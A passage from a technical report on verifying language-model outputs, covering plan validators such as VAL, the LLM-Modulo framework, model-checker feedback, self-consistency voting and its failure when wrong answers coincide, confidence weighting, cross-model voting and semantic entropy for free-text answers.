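| Take C off A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table, both clear |
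| Put C on the table | Hand holds C | All three on the table and clear; hand empty |
| Pick up A | A on the table, A clear, hand empty | Hand holds A; B and C on the table, both clear |
| Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B clear | A on B; A and C clear; hand empty |

The final state includes A on B, so VAL accepts the plan. If the model had put C on B instead of on the table, the third step would still have passed, but the fourth would have failed because B would no longer have been clear.

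The function γ(s, a) gives the state that action a produces from state s, and is undefined when a precondition of a is false. A plan a₁, …, a_T that starts in state s₀ is valid if every sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) is defined and s_T satisfies the goal. An invalid plan therefore either contains an impossible step or ends in a state that doesn't satisfy the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports that impossible steps accounted for 89% of the failed plans that four older models produced on solvable tasks.

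### Sending the error back to the model

A validator's error message can also help the model repair the plan. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Give the model the rules, the initial state and the goal, and ask for a plan.
2. Translate the answer into the validator's own action names.
3. Run the validator.
4. If the plan is valid, stop and use it.
5. Otherwise add the plan and the error message to the prompt and ask again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

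The translation in step 2 can introduce mistakes. When an action doesn't match the required format, the software in *LexiCon* (2025) replaces it with the permitted action whose spelling is closest. The verdict then applies to the translated plan, so the translated plan is the one to carry out.

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, measured how much the loop depends on a sound check. They tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems, and it solved 40 with a single try. With up to 15 rounds per problem, it solved 55 when a second GPT-4 prompt checked each plan and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked them.

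VAL's verdicts were also more reliable than GPT-4's. Every plan that VAL accepted was valid, and the 12 failures were labelled as failures. GPT-4 accepted 92 final plans, but only 54 were valid (59% precision). It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans.

That false acceptance rate of 84% overstates how often GPT-4 would accept an invalid plan in a single check. Each run ended as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had accepted. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a false acceptance rate of 18.6% on 500 Blocksworld plans. This figure is rough, because the paper's error rates imply 88 wrong verdicts but its overall accuracy implies 141. Even at 18.6%, a loop that produced 15 invalid plans in a row would accept at least one 95% of the time if the verdicts were independent.

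Stechly and colleagues extended the experiment to other problems with exact rules. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. The planning problems used STRIPS, the simple kind of planning described above, and came from Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under misleading names. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in each setting.

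| | One try | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound check, reply "wrong" | Sound check, reply names first error | Same prompt, up to 15 tries | Same prompt, up to 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

In the last two columns, the model received no feedback. Software sent the same prompt repeatedly until a sound check accepted an answer. With 15 tries, this kept at least 60% of the gain from naming the first error on every task, and all of it on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Each try also takes less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with a history of failed attempts. With a sound check, the only drawback of extra tries is the time they take, whereas the leaky software tests discussed earlier let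 more wrong answers through as the number of tries rose.

Blocksworld is the exception. Telling the model what was wrong with its plan solved 87% of problems there, while having it guess again solved only 72%, even with 25 tries. A likely reason is that the fix is nearly obvious from an error like "A is not clear", whereas recolouring one point in a network can create a new clash elsewhere. It makes sense to try repeated attempts first and add error messages if they raise the success rate on a labelled sample.

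GPT-4 did worse at graph colouring when it checked its own work, because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and went on to submit wrong ones.

### The LLM-Modulo argument and newer models

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but are useful as a source of guesses. In the LLM-Modulo framework, a model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics, such as VAL or a simulator, check correctness. Soft critics judge qualities such as style and may be language models themselves. A controller combines their objections into the next prompt, and the framework outputs a plan only after every hard critic accepts it.

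The system is as sound as its hard critics, but its chance of finding a plan depends on the model's guesses. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting methods had produced acceptable plans for 0.7% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding critics to check constraints such as the budget, with up to ten rounds, raised the success rate about sixfold, but more than nine in ten requests still ended without an acceptable plan.

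One objection is that if the rules are complete enough to check any plan, ordinary planning software can use them to find one. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that such software can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it applies. They argue that their framework is useful for messier problems, where separate programs can check the timing, resources and budget, but no single planner covers everything.

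Language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. Corrêa and colleagues tested several generations of models on 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with the plan validator VAL. They compared the models with classical planners, which had 30 minutes per task.

| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
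| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner tested | 234 | 234 |

These tasks were also much harder than the ones GPT-4 had failed. Some Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, while the benchmark used in most earlier studies has at most five. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so memory of similar tasks may have helped there. On the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after the renaming.

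The strongest model still left 115 of the 360 tasks without a valid plan, so users need a way to tell which plans are valid. Whether the model can now do that itself is an open question. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt that spelled out VAL's procedure. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, test them and write out the next state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five such checks. With feedback from a validator instead, accuracy reached 91.5%.

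On problems with three to seven blocks, the full instructions raised accuracy from 56.1% on the first attempt to 79.5%. Accuracy was only 57.5% when the prompt left out the rules and the procedure and just asked the model to reason through the plan. Feedback from a validator gave 92.7% on similar problems. The most frequent error in the self-checks was accepting a bad plan, so the user would have received most of the remaining bad plans marked as correct.

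GPT-5 judges plans more accurately still. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked it directly whether plans from a standard benchmark were valid, and it was right 99.6% of the time. Its precision and recall imply a false acceptance rate of about 0.5%. This accuracy may not carry over to longer plans or to another model's mistakes. Where formal rules already exist, running VAL on a finished plan is easy, so there is little reason to accept even a small error rate. A model's judgement is more useful where nobody has written the rules down.

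Sound feedback still helps recent models. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), models could make moves in logic puzzles and ask a program which rule the board broke. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% with a single answer and 56.0% with the checker. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved less, from 28.6% to 33.3%. The models also took many more turns with the checker, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the error messages and how much from the extra attempts.

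A validator can't show that no plan exists. If the task is impossible, the validator rejects each plan and the loop runs to its limit. Models don't reliably recognise impossible tasks either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, and the models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts. Newer reasoning models may do better. Some planning software can prove that a task is impossible, so it is worth running when a loop keeps failing.

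### Ranking plans by the rules they satisfy

When no candidate satisfies every rule, or when the rules include preferences as well as requirements, one can rank the candidates by how many formal specifications each satisfies. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) did this for driving instructions in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*.

In one study, researchers asked Llama 2 7B several times for the steps of a task such as turning right at a traffic light, then had it rewrite the steps in a fixed vocabulary of observations and actions. Software turned each set of steps into a small state machine and combined it with a model of the junction. A program called a model checker then explored the possible sequences of events and checked them against 15 rules. One rule was that the car must not go straight on unless the light is green.

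When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a counterexample. In one set of instructions, the car looks for traffic from the left, then checks for pedestrians, then turns. The checker found that the light could turn red and a car could arrive from the left during the check for pedestrians. The researchers argue that a human reader would probably miss this. They used the rankings to train the model, and the share of rules its answers satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) also uses VAL's results for training, although most systems use them to filter or repair plans.

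A simple count treats all rules as equally important, so instructions that break only the rule about pedestrians would rank above instructions that break two minor rules. It is safer to reject any candidate that breaks a mandatory rule and use the count only to rank the rest. The rules must also require that the task gets done, because a car that stays stopped forever satisfies all five rules that Yang and colleagues give as examples.

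### When the rules are wrong

If the Blocksworld rules omit the requirement that a block be clear before the hand picks it up, VAL would accept "pick up A, stack A on B" even when C is on top of A. A real robot arm following that plan would lift A with C still on it. VAL would still be sound, because the plan obeys the rules VAL was given. An unnecessary precondition in the rules makes VAL reject plans that would work.

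Such rules also assume that every action has its stated effects. In the real kitchen described earlier, SayCan's robot failed to carry out some of its correct plans, and a validator would have missed those failures. Yang and colleagues' check makes the same assumption about the car.

The rules also need testing. A plan that has worked in practice should pass, and it should fail if someone deletes a necessary step. An accepted plan that later fails in use points to a missing precondition or a wrong effect in the rules, unless the equipment was at fault. Kambhampati and colleagues want experts to review the rules once for each domain, which takes much less time than reviewing every plan.

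Language models can also write the formal rules, with uneven results. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate each plan and its setting into a formal model, which software then checked. The software couldn't read about 7% of the translations because they contained errors. On the rest, the verdicts were right 95.9% of the time, which is worse than when GPT-5 judged the plans directly. Most of the wrong verdicts were rejections of valid plans, but some formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. With GPT-4o, 35% of the translations were unusable, and the verdicts on the rest were right only 52% of the time.

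Writing a checker once and correcting it has worked better than translating each plan separately. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo wrote checkers for travel and scheduling tasks that matched the existing ones after small fixes, such as to syntax. A person can test a checker before anyone relies on it, whereas each new translation could introduce an error.

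If one model writes both the rules and the plan, the same misreading can end up in both. Suppose a user asks for block A on block B, and the model writes a task file with B on A as the goal. The file is readable, a planner finds a plan and VAL confirms it, but the robot builds the wrong tower. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) therefore measures whether a task file passes every automatic check, including a language model's review, separately from whether it matches a reference file for the same problem.

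A correctly written goal can also leave out something the user wanted. "A on B" doesn't mention C, so a plan may leave C anywhere, and in a larger task it may take apart other towers. VAL accepts plans with side effects that the rules don't forbid. Before acting, it helps to ask the user what must stay as it is and to show them the predicted final state in plain words.

Proof checkers such as Lean share this limit. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results, but it can't detect a formal statement that differs from the intended one. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Someone who understands the original problem has to read the definitions and the statement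 and list the axioms the proof depends on, but doesn't have to check the proof's steps.

Many tasks have no complete formal description. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of a wedding plan, which can look finished because nobody intends to execute it as written. Software can still check the parts that have exact rules, such as whether the costs add up to less than the budget, the hall is free on the day and the guests have time to get there from the ceremony. These checks can only rule a plan out, and the couple still has to judge matters without exact rules, such as whether the guests will enjoy the seating arrangement.

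## Sampling short answers and taking the most common

Some questions have short answers that can't be run or tested against formal rules. A simple check is to ask the model the question several times and see how often it gives the same answer. Returning the most common answer is called **self-consistency**. It requires no labelled data, training or second model. It works when the model's right answers match and its wrong answers differ, so it fails if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

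### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for questions that a model answers after writing out its reasoning. It has five steps:

1. Ask for the reasoning and then the final answer in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 25".
2. Send the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero, so that the responses can differ. Each response must start afresh, without the earlier ones in the prompt.
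3. Extract the final answer from each response and write equivalent answers the same way, so that "1,000" and "1000" count together.
4. Count how often each answer occurs.
5. Return the most common answer with its share of the votes.

If aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, the winner is

winner = arg max over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. Dividing the winner's count by the number of samples gives its share, or agreement. To check an answer that one already has, one can compare it with the winner.

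Wang and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a problem about a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The model had to find the distance between the stops. When it picked the most likely token each time, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sample it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and in another it worked out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both samples gave the right answer, 25. Taking the most common answer should work if different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

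On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was much smaller on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 79.0% to 80.7%. PaLM-540B is long out of date, but the procedure hasn't changed. Voting requires a limited set of answers that software can match, so free text needs a way to decide when two answers mean the same thing, which the next section covers.

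Counting answers also requires a rule for ties. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found ties in 7.5% of votes over 50 samples on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Always choosing the smallest tied number would favour small answers, so it is fairer to draw another sample or choose at random.

A model that reasons at length may reach its output limit before it answers. In a small trial in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B never reached an answer within 4,096 tokens and reached one in 59% of responses within 8,192. Responses without a final answer tend to come from harder questions, so anyone reporting a vote should also report how many samples produced an answer.

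### How many samples to draw

Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, because accuracy usually levelled off quickly as samples were added. A fixed number wastes samples on questions where the first few answers agree, so some methods draw one at a time and stop when the most common answer seems unlikely to change.

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a widely used stopping rule. Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. The rule ignores all other answers. Let θ be the leader's share of the votes for these two answers if sampling went on forever. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, the votes so far give θ a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, as *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows. Sampling stops when

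P(θ > ½) ≥ threshold.

With a threshold of 95%, the rule stops after four identical answers (a probability of 96.9%) but not after three (93.8%). The leading answer needs six votes if a rival answer has one, and eight if that rival has two. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, this rule drew fewer than five samples on average and was about as accurate as a vote over a fixed number of samples.

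The threshold is only a rough guide to the risk of stopping with the wrong leader. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, describe a stricter rule that does limit this risk, to a chosen value δ. It stops when

(½)^(v₁ + v₂) / ∫₀¹ q^v₁ (1 − q)^v₂ dq ≤ δ / (K − 1),

where K is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options and δ = 5%, the stricter rule needs ten identical answers instead of four.

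In both rules, the "wrong leader" is any answer other than the one the model is most likely to give. The most likely answer may itself be false. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) simulated stopping sampling once the answers reached a consensus on hard science and mathematics questions. This cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8, and the vote's error rate was 60.3% either way.

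*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists other ways to use fewer samples, such as stopping when the leading answer is stable or choosing the number of samples based on the question's estimated difficulty. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a method that alternates between solutions in words and solutions written as programs, and can stop when the two kinds agree. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two samples of the same kind if the two methods tend to go wrong in different ways.

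A provider that runs the sampling and charges for each sample has an incentive to draw more than it needs. Qiu and colleagues show how a provider could draw extra answers and insert them before the last one, so that the stopping rule appears to require every sample. Users can avoid this by doing their own sampling.

### When wrong answers match

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right three times. Whether the right answer wins the vote depends on how many of the five wrong answers are the same. If all five are different, the right answer wins by three votes to one, but if four are the same, it loses by four votes to three.

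The **collision index** is the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the same model on the same question are identical. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates it from the number of wrong answers, n, and the number of times each particular wrong answer a occurs, nₐ:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The denominator counts all pairs of wrong answers, and the numerator counts those that match. If four of the five wrong answers are the same, C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

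| How the five wrong answers split | Collision index | Result against three right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Right answer wins 3 to 1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.2 | Right answer wins 3 to 2 |
| 3, 2 | 0.4 | Tie |
| 4, 1 | 0.6 | Wrong answer wins 4 to 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Wrong answer wins 5 to 3 |

The model is right equally often in every row. The winning answers that are wrong also get a larger share of the votes than those that are right, so a user who judged by agreement alone would trust the wrong answers more.

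As Qiu and colleagues explain, the vote estimates the model's most likely answer. Drawing more samples makes that estimate depend less on luck, but it doesn't make the most likely answer any better. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. A large enough vote will almost always be right if three wrong answers each come up 20% of the time, but almost always wrong if a single wrong answer comes up the other 60%.

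Accuracy over a set of questions can therefore rise and then fall as the number of samples grows, a pattern that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports from earlier experiments. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest.

| Samples | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions | Overall |
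|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 40.7% | 67.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 36.7% | 67.8% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 57.8% |

Bahuguna measured how voting affected accuracy on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times. Taking the most common of 64 answers, rather than a single answer, lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

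Both results can be true because the losses are smaller than the gains. Suppose that on two questions a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. On a third question it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Taking the most common of many answers lowers accuracy on the first two questions from 20% to almost zero and raises it on the third from 40% to almost 100%. Accuracy falls on two of the three questions, but the average rises from 27% to 33%.

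Voting is still the better choice here for getting as many right answers as possible. But on the questions that got worse, the model was occasionally right without voting and is reliably wrong with it. Llama's results are also less informative than Qwen's, because guessing would score 25%.

### What reasoning does to the vote

Many recent models reason at length before answering. To test how this affects voting, Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in which users can switch reasoning on or off. Switching doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so differences in training can't explain differences between the two settings. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each setting, at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from three sets of competition mathematics and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

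In all ten comparisons, five for each model, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Problems | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Under half of samples right, reasoning off | Under half of samples right, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
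| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The index can be calculated only for problems with at least two wrong answers. The model made fewer mistakes when it reasoned, so the two settings don't cover the same problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both settings produced at least two wrong answers. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. The evidence comes from this agreement, because some comparisons had as few as 12 problems and several of the differences could be chance on their own.

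One might expect voting to help less with reasoning switched on. At first sight it does. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning, a gain of 1.6 points, and from 84.4% to 89.4% without it, a gain of 5 points. However, without reasoning the model also had three times as much room to improve. The share of the possible gain is

(accuracy with eight samples − accuracy with one) / (1 − accuracy with one).

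By this measure, voting achieved 31% of the possible gain with reasoning and 32% without. Althoubi also tested two Olmo models that reason and two Gemma models that don't. Counting each Qwen3 setting as a model, voting achieved an average of 25% of the possible gain on MATH-500 for both the four reasoning models and the four others. On the other problem sets, the average was 16% with reasoning and 9% without.

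The last two columns of the table help explain this. Reasoning makes the wrong answers match each other more often, which makes the vote less accurate on problems the model mostly gets wrong, but it also reduces the number of those problems. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Althoubi's figures also show that voting can use more tokens than reasoning and still be less accurate. On MATH-500, one answer with reasoning from Qwen3-8B took about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. Eight answers without reasoning took about 9,600 tokens in total, and the most common one was right 89.4% of the time.

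### Weighting votes by confidence

Giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed more confident did not improve PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues weighted each sample by the probability the model gave to its text, adjusted for length. The model scored 74.1% this way and 74.4% with a plain vote.

Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes, including by the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and a combination of six signals. Testing each on eight models and five sets of problems gave 280 comparisons with plain voting. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, five were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

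The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The experiment used only eight samples per problem and didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* cites other work in which weighting by the model's own stated confidence reduced the number of samples needed.

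Bahuguna's measurements suggest why weights often fail. They compare the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave its chosen option letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more likely than the next. A likely explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

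Over all the questions, the chosen letter was favoured by more than about 22,000 to one in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones, so the measure contains some information. But right and wrong samples for the same question did not detectably differ, and a weighted vote can only benefit from a difference within a question.

A weight that works in one setting may also be misleading in another. When Althoubi fitted the combined score to Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer raised the score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on.

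### How far to trust agreement

Some systems use agreement among samples as a confidence score and accept an answer if, say, 80% of them match. Ding measured how often such answers are wrong. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond.

| Model and prompt | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Share of these that were wrong |
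|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the largest of these models and its samples agreed most often, but its majority answers were no more accurate than the mini model's. If a rule accepted its high-agreement answers, only 52% of them would be correct.

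The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and the mini model on 48 questions with known versions, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more but were no more accurate. In a smaller test of newer models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A few of the benchmark's official answers may be wrong, which would make these error rates look too high.

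Agreement still carries some information. In all twelve of Ding's combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the majority was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. (A rank correlation is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.) Agreement can work much better on easier problems, such as MATH-500, where Althoubi found that it had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 for the Qwen3 models, with or without reasoning.

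Multiple-choice questions limit any such score, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses. If its accuracy is a and a guess is right with probability c, it knows the answer to a fraction

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

of the questions. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions, so K is 18.1% and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that no score based on its output could have an AUROC above 0.735 there. Agreement reached 0.605, which is poor but less so than it would seem against a maximum of 1.

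For very weak models, agreement between samples may be almost no evidence that the answer is correct. In Bahuguna's experiment, when at least 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples were widely split.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues investigated why samples agree on wrong answers. For each question in Ding's data, they estimated how often the model gave each answer in other runs, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers for GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% for AIME. For five other models with public weights, it reproduced almost all of the agreement. Much of the agreement therefore comes from a stable tendency to give one particular wrong answer, which further samples will mostly repeat.

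### Voting across different models

Different models may tend to give different answers, so a vote across models might cancel mistakes that one model keeps repeating. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

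The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%, so it may be a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which model is best. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had made their mistakes independently, at least eight of the 15 would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group "knows" the answers even when the vote fails.

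The usual formula for the variance of an average shows why adding voters stops helping. Score each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each vote has variance σ² across questions and every pair of voters has correlation ρ, then the share of N votes that are wrong has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With enough voters, the share of wrong votes is then close to its average on every question, and the majority is right as long as that average is well below half. If the errors are correlated, the variance stays above σ²ρ however many voters there are, because on some questions most of them are wrong together. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, 15 voters reduce the variance only as much as 2.9 independent voters would, and adding more can never match more than 3.3 independent voters.

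The formula also applies to repeated samples from one model. The samples are independent for any fixed question, but they are correlated across a set of questions because all samples for a given question are drawn from the same answer probabilities.

Using models from different companies doesn't remove the correlation between their errors. Ding found 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and the models chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their general habits in choosing options would account for about five matches. In a study Bahuguna cites, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each right about nine times in ten on financial questions. Questions that both models consistently got wrong were 3.5 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

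Disagreement between runs can be more useful for deciding which questions need another check. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on each of 172 questions about short videos. The majority vote scored 77.4%, while a single run scored 78.5%, a difference of about two questions. Saluru then kept the answers on which all three runs agreed and sent the other 31 questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which raised the score to 82.0%. On a larger set of 1,001 questions, the same method scored 68.4%, against 67.0% for the best single run. The method can't correct mistakes that all three runs share.

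A model can also examine why the samples disagree. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model compares the competing lines of reasoning at the point where they split. With small models, this method scored about 3.2 percentage points higher than majority voting on average. A trained verifier can also score the samples, as the section on combining checks explains.

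### Tests to run before relying on a vote

For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options shows whether the model's choice depends on their position. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA Diamond questions, drawing 50 samples in the original order and in each of two random orders. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% for the mini model and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for the mini model and 56% for GPT-4.1. The falls in accuracy are uncertain with so few questions, but both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

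To run this test, one can sample answers with the options in several orders, convert each chosen letter back to the text of its option and count the votes by text. If the winner changes with the order, high agreement within one order is weak evidence that the answer is correct. In regular use, it makes sense to spread the samples over several orders. For questions without options, a similar test is to reword the question without changing its meaning or to ask for a different method of solution.

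Measuring the error rate at high agreement requires a labelled sample like the one described at the start of the report. An evaluator can group the questions by the share of responses that gave the most common answer, then count how often that answer is wrong in each group. The most important group is the one the system would accept without further checks, and it needs to be large enough to give a narrow confidence interval.

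The same labelled sample can show whether more votes would help. If the wrong answers to a question are scattered, extra samples may make the right answer the most common. If the collision index is high and fewer than half the samples are right, extra samples will probably favour the wrong answer, and the question needs a different check.

The vote should also beat alternatives that cost the same, such as a single answer from the same model with reasoning switched on or from a stronger model. A vote across models should be compared with the best individual model. That model should be chosen on one part of the labelled sample and compared with the vote on the rest, because part of the highest scorer's lead on any one set of questions is luck.

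## Comparing several free-text answers

Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters but fails for sentences. If a model gives the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", a program that compares the text finds three different answers and no majority. Longer answers may also agree only in part, as when two biographies share nine facts but give different birth years. Researchers have extended sampling to free text by grouping answers by meaning, by testing each sentence separately and by having a model choose the most typical answer.

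### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced **semantic entropy**, which applies the measure to the meanings of answers instead of their wording:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Start a group with the first answer, then compare each later answer with one member of every existing group.
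3. Add the answer to a group if the two answers entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Otherwise start a new group.
4. Estimate the probability p of each group by adding up the probabilities the model gave to its answers or, more simply, by taking the group's share of the samples.
5. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, and treat the answer as doubtful if H is above a chosen cutoff.

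Entailment has to hold in both directions because "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse.

Suppose a model answers a question about when a bridge opened ten times, each time in different words.

| Meaning | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| It opened in 1923 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| It opened in 1930 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
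| Semantic entropy | | | 0.80 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if they all meant different things. A program that compared only the wording would get 2.30 here too.

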